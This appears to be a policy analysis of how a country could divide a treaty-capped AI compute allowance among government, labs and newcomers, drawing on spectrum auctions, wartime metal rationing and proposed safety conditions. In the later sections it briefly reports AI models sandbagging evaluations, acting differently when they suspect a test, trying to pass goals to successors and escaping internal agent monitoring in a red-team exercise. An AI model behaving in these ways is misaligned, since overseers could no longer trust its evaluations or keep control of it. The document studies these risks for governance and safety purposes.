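The buyers of federal spectrum pay to relocate its government users. Broadband Breakfast's *Relocation Costs an Important Part of Federal Spectrum Studies* (2026) reports that an auction of federal spectrum is valid only if it raises at least 110 percent of the relocation costs. Suppose the example country's army gave up 10,000 units, which would sell for $500 million at the auction price of $50,000 each. Under the same rule, the sale could go ahead only if the army's moving costs were no more than about $455 million. A $470 million move would fail the test, even though the sale would raise $30 million more than the move cost.

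Moving compute allowance from the army to a lab should cost much less than moving radio spectrum. The army could switch off some chips, and Lab A could switch on some of its own. The main costs would be rewriting software to run on fewer chips and abandoning secure data centres that the army had already built.

A 2025 law directs NTIA to find 500 megahertz of federal spectrum for commercial use. The Congressional Research Service's *Spectrum Provisions in P.L. 119-21, the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* explains that the search excludes the bands from 3.1 to 3.45 gigahertz and from 7.4 to 8.4 gigahertz. Together they cover 1,350 megahertz, nearly three times what NTIA has to find. Senators on the Armed Services Committee said they had secured the first exclusion of specific bands from the FCC's general auction authority (Senator Fischer's office, 2025).

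The law also funds a report every two years on the value of federally held spectrum, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). A similar report on compute would show legislators how much the reserve would be worth to other users, though they might still decide that defence justifies it.

### Priority under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US government move its orders ahead of private ones. Under Subpart 11.6 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, orders rated DX come before those rated DO, and both come before unrated orders. A supplier that can't fill every order on time must fill the rated ones first, and the Act protects it from liability to the customers who have to wait. A supplier with a rated order must also pass the rating on to its own suppliers.

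Federal agencies issued more than 2.5 million priority ratings from fiscal years 2018 to 2024, according to *Defense Production Act* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress. By a rough estimate, the Defense Department issued 84 percent of them, because it rates all its procurement contracts. The NDIA, a defence industry association, says that very few programmes receive the top rating, DX, from the Secretary of Defense.

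When nearly every military order has the same rating, the rating cannot show which order is urgent. During the COVID-19 pandemic, more than ten companies with rated orders were trying to buy the same scarce fabric for masks and ventilators. Officials from several agencies had to start meeting to discuss how a new rating would affect suppliers. Ratings had also failed to prevent delays in 1973 and early 1974. GAO found that shortages of steel, aluminium and electronic components held up some vital federal programmes during that period.

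The Act also lets the government direct how suppliers distribute scarce goods, but GAO found only one such order in the same seven years. Officials used it in April 2020 to make two companies sell imported face masks to the health department.

Nobody knows how much these ratings harm other customers, because agencies cannot see whether a supplier delayed unrated orders. Under a compute cap, a rated order would almost always take compute from someone else, so the government should record who lost it. It would also need larger penalties, because the Act's $10,000 fine dates from 1950 and is less than a year's scarcity rent on two units.

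Congress may narrow the priority power. In April 2026, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would limit the power to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026). Officials might also try to use the Defense Production Act directly against an AI lab. That possibility arose in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic (Grantham-Philips, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, 2026).

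### Why wartime priorities failed

The United States relied on priority ratings early in the Second World War, but they soon lost their meaning. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) describes how officials gave the top rating, A-1, to almost every contract because nobody wanted to be blamed for a late delivery. Contractors then gave the same rating to their subcontractors. The government split A-1 into ten levels in November 1941 and later added higher ratings, but an A-1 rating had come to give a contractor little more than permission to look for metal.

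Ratings decided whose orders were filled first but did not limit how much anyone could order. In January 1942, the military and other war agencies planned to buy about $60 billion of goods that year, but planners thought the economy could produce only about $40 billion. *Full Tide of War*, part of a government history of the war effort, recounts that dozens and perhaps hundreds of production lines briefly closed that summer and autumn because they ran out of materials.

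The War Production Board, which oversaw the war economy, first tried to decide how much of each material every large factory could buy. This required more staff and information than the board had. In November 1942 it announced a simpler system, the Controlled Materials Plan, which covered only steel, copper and aluminium.

### The Controlled Materials Plan, step by step

The plan worked like this:

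1. Each claimant agency, such as the Navy Department, told the board how much of each metal its programmes needed.
2. The board compared the claims with the supply it expected.
3. The board's Requirements Committee set an allotment for each agency, which had to cut its programmes to fit.
4. The agency divided its allotment among its main contractors and gave each a number that worked as a ration ticket.
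5. The contractors passed parts of their allotments to subcontractors, until the tickets reached a mill.
6. The mill filled the orders and reported its shipments to the board.

Under the War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942), agencies had to support their claims with bills of materials, which listed the metal in each product. The claimant agencies had representatives on the Requirements Committee, but its chairman made the decisions. The plan started with seven claimant agencies. By August 1943 there were fourteen, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1943), and they received new allotments every quarter.

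The agencies always asked for more metal than there was. In one quarter, they claimed 19.6 million tons of carbon steel, 27.5 percent more than the expected supply. The board cut their claims to 16.9 million tons, still about 10 percent more than the expected supply, possibly to push the mills to produce more. A government under a compute treaty could not allot more than its national allowance in this way, because the country would break the treaty if every agency used its full allotment.

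Agencies did not use everything they received. In one quarter, they passed on only 93.2 percent of their carbon steel to contractors. Some had exaggerated their needs or kept metal for emergencies, while others had cut their programmes or found metal elsewhere.

Many historians credit the plan with nearly doubling munitions production between 1942 and 1943. Landon-Lane and Rockoff doubt this, because monthly figures show that production had already reached 86 percent of its wartime peak when the plan became compulsory in July 1943. By then the metals were no longer very scarce. Their argument about timing is persuasive, so the plan is better evidence of how to keep accounts than of how to raise output.

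### Whose share a government contract uses

Government agencies rent much of their computing from companies that would also want shares of the allowance. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion in total. In July 2025 it awarded AI contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

Suppose the example country's army rents 20,000 units from Lab A. Under grandfathering with set-asides, the government has 80,000 units and Lab A has 366,667. The result depends on whose share the contract uses:

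| The contract counts toward | Compute for government | Lab A's compute for others | National total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government's share | 80,000 | 366,667 | 800,000 |
| Lab A's share | 100,000 | 346,667 | 800,000 |
| Both shares | 80,000 | 346,667 | 780,000 |
| Neither share | 100,000 | 366,667 | 820,000 |

Counting the contract toward neither share would break the treaty, and counting it toward both would leave 20,000 units unused. Counting it only toward Lab A's share would keep to the cap, but the government could then exceed its reserve whenever it signed a contract.

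The contract should therefore count toward the government's share. The army could transfer permits for 20,000 units to Lab A with the order, as wartime agencies sent ration tickets to their contractors, and take the permits back when the contract ended. The price should then fall too, because Lab A would be supplying only chips and electricity, which cost $10,000 a unit. Charging the full $16,000 would give it an extra $120 million a year.

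Small purchases need a different rule, because it would be impractical to transfer a fraction of a chip each time a tax office bought a chatbot subscription. Manufacturers that sold common parts to many customers posed the same problem under the Controlled Materials Plan, so they could get their metal directly from the War Production Board. Ordinary subscriptions could count toward the supplier's share of compute, while any contract that reserved chips for the government would count toward the government's share.

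The contract should also cover what happens to any model trained with government compute. If Lab A could sell that model to other customers, it would gain training compute beyond its own share. The government could limit the model to public-sector use or require Lab A to give up an equal amount of its own compute.

### Classified work and treaty inspectors

A military that shows inspectors what its computers do may reveal its weapons, codes or intelligence targets. If the treaty limits only the number of chips, inspectors can count them without seeing what they compute. The New START nuclear treaty, which expired in February 2026, handled a similar problem by letting each side cover its warheads while the other side's inspectors counted them.

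The War Production Board also had to supply secret work. The Manhattan District, which built the atomic bomb, received metal through the Controlled Materials Plan, according to the Manhattan District History's *General Priorities Program*. The District could also obtain directives that overrode normal production. A government could likewise count classified compute in the national total without publishing what the compute is for.

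If the treaty also limits the size of training runs, as Scher and colleagues propose, inspectors would need some assurance, beyond a count of the chips, that a secret cluster was not exceeding the limit. At the pace Scher and colleagues assume, 80,000 H100-equivalents could reach their limit of 10^24 operations in about three and a half hours. Slow cabling would make large training runs harder, and inspectors could check the cables without reading any data.

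The government could also keep its secret sites few and small by running tax, health and weather systems in ordinary data centres. Other countries would then have less reason to suspect it of hiding military training runs in a large civilian reserve.

### Stopping the reserve from growing

An agency that sets its own reserve has a strong incentive to set it high, because it is blamed for a shortage, while any excess reduces the compute left for other users. The American military's allowances for hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which were based on its needs, grew even as the national cap fell. In 1942, reviewers at the War Production Board found supply officers rushing to finish goods that would have spent two years in storage. Some shipyards had steel they could not use for 18 months, while the builders of anti-submarine ships urgently needed it.

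The reviewers caught this because they did not work for the agencies that made the claims. A compute reserve needs reviewers who are equally independent and are cleared to see classified plans. They could ask for a list of systems, with each one's model, expected workload and start date. Written procedures would help too. In June 2026 GAO recommended that the Defense Department explain how it weighs outside views when it studies whether to give up spectrum, and the department agreed.

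Before an agency installs its chips, it can easily return unused compute, because the government can lease the permission to someone else. Once the chips are in a classified building, outsiders probably can't use them. The government should therefore release permission in stages, as each data centre is ready, instead of releasing 80,000 units at the start.

A smaller reserve combined with emergency priority would leave less compute idle. Suppose the example country reserved 60,000 units and let its president take up to 40,000 more from the labs and newcomers for 90 days in a declared emergency. These companies would gain 20,000 units in normal times and lose about 6 percent of their compute in an emergency. The government could pay them the market price, about $158 million for the full 90 days. Labs can save a training run and resume it later, so a pause would do less damage than a permanent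 cut.

The legislature could also give the reserve an expiry date, and would then have to reconsider the reserve's size. The Defense Production Act has had an expiry date from the start, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Congress has renewed the Act at least 53 times, Taxpayers for Common Sense reports, and let it lapse from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025. Most of its powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026, and that August the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) drafted an extension of only ten weeks.

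Renewals this frequent leave little time for a real review, and a lapse could shut down military systems. For compute, the law could instead cut the reserve by a tenth each year unless the legislature voted to keep it. After one missed vote, the example country's reserve would fall from 80,000 units to 72,000. The army would be under pressure to justify its needs but would keep most of its compute in the meantime.

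## Making shares depend on safety practices

Labs answer mainly to their owners, while government agencies answer to the public for how they use their compute, so a government may want to attach safety requirements to labs' shares. One type of requirement, a *condition of entry*, denies a share to any lab that fails to meet a set standard. Another, a *bonus*, gives larger shares to labs with better practices. A third, a *rule on use*, requires every lab to use part of its share for particular purposes.

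### Entry conditions, bonuses and rules on use

An entry standard could include risk assessments, advance approval, reports on data-centre use and checks before a model's release, as Belfield (2025) suggests in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) adds tools to catch AI agents that start unauthorised training runs, and security strong enough to prevent the theft of a lab's most important software. The Diffusion Rule set a similar condition by requiring outside certification of data-centre security.

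An all-or-nothing condition is hard to enforce against a large lab. Plain grandfathering gives Lab A 400,000 units, worth $2.4 billion a year in scarcity rent, and many customers depend on them. A government would hesitate to cut Lab A off over a late risk assessment. It could instead withhold part of the share until Lab A complied, as the EPA does with HFC allowances.

A bonus avoids the cliff edge, but under a cap it takes compute from other labs. Suppose the government multiplies Lab B's claim on the 660,000-unit general pool by 1.1 because assessors rate its practices highly. B gets about 234,200 units instead of 220,000, and the extra units are worth $85 million a year. Lab A loses about 11,800 units and Lab C about 2,400, even if their own practices have not changed. The bonus also rewards a careful lab with more compute, which the treaty limits because it is dangerous.

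A rule on how compute is used does not change the size of each share. The most detailed proposals for such rules come from the AI Futures Project, which produced Plan A.

### The 70 and 25 percent minimums

The group published *How to pace the US frontier* in August 2026, soon after more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter on slowing AI development. Its proposals were for American regulation without a treaty, although the group expected most of them to suit an international agreement too. The proposals were tentative, and the group had worked on them for less than a week.

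The simplest proposal is a temporary pause, in which labs could use their compute only to serve customers. A longer-lasting version would require each lab to use at least 70 percent of its compute for outside customers and at least 25 percent for published safety research. That leaves no more than 5 percent for improving models. In the example country, the rule would divide the shares from plain grandfathering like this:

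| Use | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside customers (at least 70 percent) | 280,000 | 168,000 | 56,000 |
| Published safety research (at least 25 percent) | 100,000 | 60,000 | 20,000 |
| Improving models (at most 5 percent) | 20,000 | 12,000 | 4,000 |
| **Total** | **400,000** | **240,000** | **80,000** |

At the pace Scher and colleagues assume, a training run the size of Grok 4's would take Lab A almost ten months on all 20,000 of its units, and it would take Lab C four years.

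A requirement to spend at least 25 percent of compute on safety would mean at least a fourfold increase in safety's share at Anthropic. The company estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of its research compute in one week of 2026, according to Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. Safety's share of total compute was smaller, because the total also includes serving customers. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that this accounted for less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026.

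Newcomer D could not comply, because it will have no customers until it has trained a model. A government would have to exempt new labs for a year or two, and also stop Lab A from setting up a new lab to use the exemption.

Serving customers can also help a lab improve its models. An outside company could generate training data on the lab's chips and sell it to the lab, or the lab could train on customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project proposes that labs agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on customer data.

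The law would also need to specify an averaging period. If the 5 percent limit were a yearly average, Lab A could put all 400,000 units into one training run for 18 days. A two-week average would allow this for only 17 hours.

### Why the safety research must be public

A regulator would struggle to check the 25 percent minimum if it had to decide which experiments counted as safety research. Much research makes a model both safer and more capable, and the lab knows far more about each experiment than the regulator does. The AI Futures Project would instead make labs publish the code and results. A lab that used this compute to improve its models would then pay for all of the research but share the benefit with its competitors. Auditors could mainly check that the lab had published everything, instead of judging what each project was for.

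The drawback is that a lab may keep its best code out of safety experiments because it doesn't want competitors to see it, which would make the research less relevant to the models people use. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests starting with a minimum of about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm if labs spent all of it on capabilities. With advance approval, labs could withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask the auditors for further exceptions, but the auditors would make sure labs published any progress in capabilities. If the pilot produced useful safety research, the minimum could rise to 25 percent.

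For Lab A, the pilot would cover 20,000 units. Publication has an extra drawback under a treaty, though, because if a safety team finds a way to train models with half the compute, publishing it would let every holder in every country do more with the same share. Auditors would need authority to delay releasing such findings.

By November the group was also promoting a method that relies on classification. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting capabilities research to a fraction of each lab's compute, such as 15 percent. Labs would log every job on their chips, and anything that made models more capable would count towards the cap even if it also made them safer. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) accept that no definition can be exact and would rather count too much work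 as capabilities than too little. A broad definition makes evasion harder but discourages safety work that also improves capabilities.

### What the auditors would do

The auditors would have about as much access as employees, and could work inside the lab. They would check that compute reported as serving customers was used for that, and that none of the results were reused as training data. AI systems could do some of the checking, and the auditors could erase those systems' memories afterwards to protect trade secrets.

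Dean and Larsen's full version of the November plan (2026) would have labs publish their compute use every two weeks, along with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the lab had classified as unrelated to capabilities. Dean and Larsen argue that extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6 percent even if labs tried to cheat. If that means 6 percent of all compute, Lab A could hide 24,000 units, more than the 20,000 the August rule would let it use to improve models. The same error would matter less under a 15 percent cap, which would allow 60,000 units.

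Entry conditions would need much the same accounts. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) points out that a lab could follow every required safeguard on the chips inspectors know about and ignore the safeguards on the rest. Lifland also warns against approving only large training runs. Researchers would keep finding better algorithms while they waited, so the next approved run could bring a sudden jump in ability.

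### How much the rules would slow a lab

In its projections, the AI Futures Project assumes that the 70 and 25 percent minimums start when AI can fully automate software engineering. It also assumes that published safety research advances capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would, so a lab would in effect spend 10 percent of its compute on improving models.

Gan's economic model estimates how much longer a lab would take to develop advanced AI if it spent less of its compute on capabilities research. The model assumes that a lab spending half its compute on this research would take 18 months to get from automated software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts. It also assumes that research speed is proportional to the square root of the compute used, and that the lab's total compute doubles every six months. Halving the research share adds 4.1 months. By the same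 formula, cutting it to 10 percent adds about ten months. If the lab's compute did not grow, as under a fixed national allowance, cutting the share to 10 percent would add about 22 months to the same 18-month baseline.

A formula used by Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives a similar answer:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If labour stays the same, cutting research compute from 50 to 10 percent of total compute slows software progress to about 48 percent of its former pace. The effect could be larger because AI, which needs compute to run, now does much of the labour. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year.

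Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, doesn't think a one-year slowdown is enough, and argues for pausing research as soon as possible and negotiating a much longer international slowdown. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

A rule on use also leaves most of the chips in place. If the treaty collapsed, Lab A could move 280,000 units from customers to research. Forethought makes this objection to Plan A, comparing the stored-up compute to dry tinder. Chips that can only run finished models would reduce the danger.

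### When safety research should get the most compute

A fixed percentage adds most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak. The AI Futures Project would prefer to have that time later, when the danger is greater and AI can help with safety research. One way is to let labs use only models at least nine months old for AI research, which slows progress more as models improve. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates compute caps as equal to such delays or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes requiring 25 percent of compute for safety once models score 205 on a capabilities index, and more after that. GPT-6 Astra scores 169 on that index.

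Gan reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, because safety knowledge gained early reduces every later risk. In the model, a lab that goes at full speed has a 75 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Spending a constant 14.8 percent of compute on safety, taken from customers, lowers this to 57.7 percent. If the safety share instead starts above a third and falls to 5 percent by the halfway point, it takes the same amount from customers and lowers the chance to 51 percent.

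These figures rest on the AI Futures Project's own guesses about risk, so they are not independent evidence. The disagreement depends on how much more productive safety research becomes as AI improves. Gan's result in favour of early spending can reverse only if that productivity more than triples over the period. Productivity might rise that much if AI takes over most of the research.

Gan also considers whether the compute should come from customers or from research. Taking it from customers reduces the services they get now, while taking it from research delays the better models they would get later. In Gan's model, taking it from research does less harm if a lab devotes more than about 64 percent of its compute to research. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73 percent of its compute went to uses other than serving paying customers in early 2026, although that includes serving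 free users. This figure supports the AI Futures Project's choice to take the compute from research.

### Limits based on assessed risk

Compute percentages are only a rough guide to danger, so the AI Futures Project's preferred long-term system would limit risk directly. Several independent assessors would study each lab's plans and estimate the chance that its work would cause an irreversible AI takeover in the coming month. The regulator would average these estimates, weighting the assessors the same way for every lab, and require each lab's average to stay below a limit such as 1 percent.

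That number comes from a worked example in which regulation cuts the total risk of takeover from 75 to 40 percent. Three labs that each ran a 1 percent risk every month would reach a combined risk of 40 percent after 17 months. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that this monthly risk is enormously high, and compares it with the American aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. One percent a month is about one in 73,000 per hour.

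A government could let a lab use its full share only while the lab's estimated risk stayed below this limit. It would then have to divide a limited amount of permitted risk among the labs, as well as compute. If D became a fourth frontier lab and the total permitted risk stayed the same, each lab's limit would have to fall to 0.75 percent.

The main advantage of a risk limit over a percentage rule is that labs gain from reducing danger in any way they can. Under a percentage rule, a lab has little reason to choose a safer design that needs ten times as much compute, but under a risk limit, that design could let the lab keep working. A risk limit would also give a lab a reason to withdraw a model it caught trying to pass its own goals to its successor, while a percentage rule does not require withdrawal.

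The AI Futures Project's own comparison also finds serious weaknesses. Labs would press assessors to call their models safe. A monthly estimate might not reward long-term safety research or include the risk that a competitor would steal a model. Above all, a hostile government could pressure the assessors to punish a lab it disliked, and the lab could not easily prove bias. A percentage rule, by contrast, applies equally to every lab, and checking the records can reveal whether an official ignored a breach.

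No one could quickly tell whether an assessor's risk estimates were accurate. A year without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that the risk was low, because a lab would have an 89 percent chance of getting through the year without one if the true monthly risk was 1 percent, and a 69 percent chance if it was 3 percent.

A government could limit the scope for abuse by combining the two methods and giving assessors power over only the compute a lab uses to improve its models. Lab A would then risk losing 20,000 units instead of 400,000, and officials who wanted to punish it could halt its research but not its business.

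### State laws that could become conditions

Three US states already impose duties that an allocation law could copy. The first two rows are based on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the third on Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
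| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Audits start in 2028 | Annual independent audits of large frontier developers |

Making shares depend on these duties would greatly increase the cost of breaking them. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, and a firm would lose the same amount in scarcity rent if it lost 167 units for a year.

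Publishing a framework is a weak test of safety, because a lab can promise very little. If its share depended on keeping its promises, it would have a reason to promise even less. The allocation law would therefore need to set its own minimum requirements for what the frameworks contain. The Illinois audits could provide better evidence once they begin. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so D would need separate rules. Dean and Larsen suggest adding compute reports to the SB 53 frameworks and later moving them to a channel with stronger penalties, such as financial disclosures.

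State laws may not last. The federal government has opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. A reader of the AI Futures Project post objected that no federal statute explicitly covers compute allocation. But a country that divided a treaty allowance would probably need a new statute anyway, and could write the safety duties into it.

Gan notes that six AI and chip companies voluntarily agreed in the White House Accord of September 2026 to monitor their models and let independent auditors assess their controls. The accord does not set an amount of compute for safety research.

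### What outside evaluators can measure

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists claims that a verifier might have to confirm, including which safety tests a lab ran, their results and how much compute the lab used. Compute use is the easiest of these to check, given good records. Evaluators can also measure many of a model's abilities. A lab might train its model to do badly on these tests on purpose, but the AI Futures Project expects that further training on the tested task would usually expose this.

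It is much harder to measure how a model will behave when it thinks nobody is testing it. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A good score may therefore show only that the model behaves well in tests. If shares depended on such scores, labs would have a financial reason to train models to pass the tests.

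Evaluators can test a lab's safeguards more directly. Two researchers from the evaluation group METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes several ways to avoid the monitoring and reports that it did not cover reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. OpenAI now monitors every such run of its most capable models. A regulator could make part of a lab's share depend on fixing faults like these within a set time. The regulator would not need to estimate the chance of catastrophe, but passing such a test doesn't show that the model itself is safe.

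### Objections to safety conditions

*Labs would comply only on paper.* LawAI's *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* describes "governance misspecification", in which a legal rule fails because it relies on a poor substitute for its real aim. A compute minimum for safety could fail this way. At the example's price of $16,000 a unit, Lab A would have to run $1.6 billion worth of safety research a year. If it had too few researchers, it might use the compute on large, pointless experiments. Publication would at least let outsiders see the waste, and starting at 5 percent would give labs time to hire. The law could also let a lab give the research reserve any safety compute it cannot use.

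*Labs would capture their assessors.* An assessor that wants another contract has a reason to be lenient, and a lab that grants access voluntarily can withdraw it after a critical report. A reader of the AI Futures Project post pointed to bank examiners, who have a legal right of entry and can arrive unannounced. An allocation law could give AI assessors the same right. The regulator could also assign assessors to labs, rotate them and pay them from a levy on compute shares. Assessors could still hope for a later job at the lab, so they would also need a waiting period before taking one.

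*Large labs would find the rules easier to meet.* Lab A can spread the cost of lawyers, logging systems and safety staff over five times as many units as Lab C. A bonus would add to this advantage if assessors rewarded the size of a safety team. The 25 percent minimum is fairer because it grows with a lab's share, and the AI Futures Project would let labs meet it by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits. Lab C could give its 20,000 units to these nonprofits without hiring a large team, and could use what Labs A and B published.

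*Cutting a lab's share every time it reported an incident would penalize honest labs.* Labs would look for fewer problems and describe them narrowly. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* argues that Europe's reporting duty has an uncertain scope and needs stronger incentives for voluntary reports. In American aviation, pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to NASA can usually avoid a penalty. A compute regulator could likewise leave a lab's share alone if the lab reported a fault on time and fixed it, and cut the share if the lab hid one.

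This protection should not extend to lawsuits from people the lab had harmed. Weil, Arnold and Bullock, in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, warn that exemptions from liability are risky while nobody knows how large the dangers are or how to prevent them. They also want the law to protect employees who disclose a public danger even if the lab has broken no rule. A regulator could not rely on labs alone to report their faults, since a lab might still gain more by hiding a serious fault than it would lose through the penalty.

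## One national project or several labs

Safety conditions leave compute with private labs and try to control how they use it. A government could instead set up a national project, a single effort that the state leads or sponsors, and give it most or all of the country's frontier training compute. There are several arrangements between that and fully separate labs:

| Arrangement | Who holds the labs' compute | Who chooses the experiments | Who sells the models |
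|---|---|---|---|
| Full merger | The government | One management | The project, if it sells them at all |
| Public-private consortium | A joint body, with companies as partners or contractors | The joint body | Licensed companies |
| Shared facility | A common data centre that gives each lab time | Each lab | Each lab |
| Separate shares | Each lab | Each lab | Each lab |

In a shared facility, labs would take turns on the same machines, as INCITE's research teams do.

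### Who supports which arrangement

The call for outright state ownership is recent. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) argues that private owners should not control a technology as dangerous as a weapon of mass destruction. A few days later, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman added that the government should expropriate the companies rather than bail them out.

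Security concerns lead others to the idea of a national project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that China's Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. In *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that around 2026 or 2027, officials in Washington would start asking whether they needed a Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially any mental task as well as a person. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) examines a project under direct government control and suggests that the Defense Production Act might provide the legal power, because it lets the president make companies accept defence contracts.

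The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) contains the best-known official proposal. It urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The specific steps it recommended were multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a DX rating to put their orders first, which makes the program closer to a consortium than its name implies. The program's aim was to speed up AI development, the opposite of a treaty that slows it down.

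Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and leading companies, modelled on the F-35 fighter programme. The project would get the newest chips first, and perhaps eventually all of them. Private labs could join, build smaller models or adapt the project's models. Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five, including safety and resistance to misuse, but last on feasibility. The national project comes first only on security.

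*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that middle-sized powers pool computing, researchers and data. It suggests that they share the first and most expensive stage of training. That arrangement would also suit labs in a shared facility.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes that merging Western efforts would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. Forethought is very unsure of this, but warns against confidence in a merger. Plan A also keeps several developers, and Axios' *First look* (2026) describes spreading power across more companies and countries as one of the plan's aims.

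Forethought has been more favourable to a single project that several democracies control. Its paper *An international project to develop AGI*, part of *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), tentatively calls such a project feasible and desirable. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, and the project would hire one or more companies to do the work. The author has since become more hesitant, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to lead companies to solve the main safety problems.

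### How much compute pooling would add

A simple formula gives the largest training run a developer can complete:

largest run = units × operations per second per unit × seconds

At the pace Scher and colleagues assume, one H100-equivalent performs about 10^15 operations a second. Suppose the example country uses plain grandfathering and each developer spends its whole share on training:

| Developer | Units | Largest run in 100 days (operations) | Time to train a model like Grok 4 |
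|---|---|---|---|
| Lab C | 80,000 | 0.7 × 10^27 | 72 days |
| Lab B | 240,000 | 2.1 × 10^27 | 24 days |
| Lab A | 400,000 | 3.5 × 10^27 | 14 days |
| Three labs merged | 720,000 | 6.2 × 10^27 | 8 days |
| Entire allowance | 800,000 | 6.9 × 10^27 | 7 days |

Pooling all 800,000 units would double the largest possible run, because Lab A already has half of them. If the government and the universities kept their shares, the largest run would be 1.8 times its current size. Lab A could match the doubled run by training for 200 days instead of 100. It could also reach the same ability by waiting about seven and a half months for better algorithms, if the operations needed for a given ability fall threefold a year, as in the estimate Scher and colleagues cite.

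The gain from pooling compute is larger when no lab dominates. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates that putting American compute under one organisation would give the largest project four to five times as much, bringing forward the growth in training runs by about a year. It projects a further year's gain if the government also supports an expansion, with spending of up to $244 billion a year. A binding cap would prevent that expansion.

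All these figures hold only if the chips can work together. Belfield cites an experiment in which training a small model across separate sites was 1.7 to 2.3 times slower. A slowdown that large would cancel most or all of the gain from doubling, so the government might have to move the chips into one place first.

Pooling compute adds very little if the treaty also limits the size of each run. Under Scher and colleagues' limit, pooling would cut Lab A's time for the largest legal run from 42 minutes to 21. If the limit were a thousand times higher, even Lab C could complete the largest legal run alone in under five months. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A would use a rising ceiling on what models can do. A lab that had already reached that ceiling would have no reason to do a bigger run.

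A shared facility could help smaller labs without a merger. Suppose each lab keeps half its share for customers and puts the other half into a shared facility with 360,000 units in total. Lab C contributes 40,000 units, a ninth of the total, so it gets the whole facility for about 41 days a year. In that time it could complete a run that would take a full year on its 40,000 units alone.

### Duplicated work and independent ideas

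Separate labs repeat much of each other's work. If all three each trained a model the size of Grok 4, they would use 1.5 × 10^27 operations in total. Training one base model together and then adapting it separately would save two-thirds of that, or about 16 days of their combined compute. Abecassis and colleagues point out that the compute needed to train a model, unlike the compute needed to run it, does not depend on how many people use it. Partners can therefore share one training run and still serve all their customers.

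Every product built on a shared base model would inherit its flaws. Plan A relies on AI systems from other companies and countries to monitor each developer's models. That check would be weaker if the monitoring systems and the models they monitor came from the same base model, because they might share its flaws.

Separate labs are also more likely to try different ideas. If three labs each take a different approach to a safety problem, and each approach has an independent 40 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78 percent. A merged project that put all its compute into one approach would have to raise that approach's chance from 40 to 78 percent to do as well. In practice the labs' advantage would be smaller, since their researchers read the same papers and often move from one lab to another.

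Having several labs also raises the chance that at least one fails, which matters when a single failure could be disastrous. If three labs each have an independent 10 percent chance of losing control of a dangerous model, the chance that at least one does is about 27 percent. Several teams are therefore better for finding safety methods, where one success can help everyone, but worse for training models that could do irreversible harm. A government could merge only the riskiest training runs, as Belfield suggests, and leave smaller models and most safety research to separate labs.

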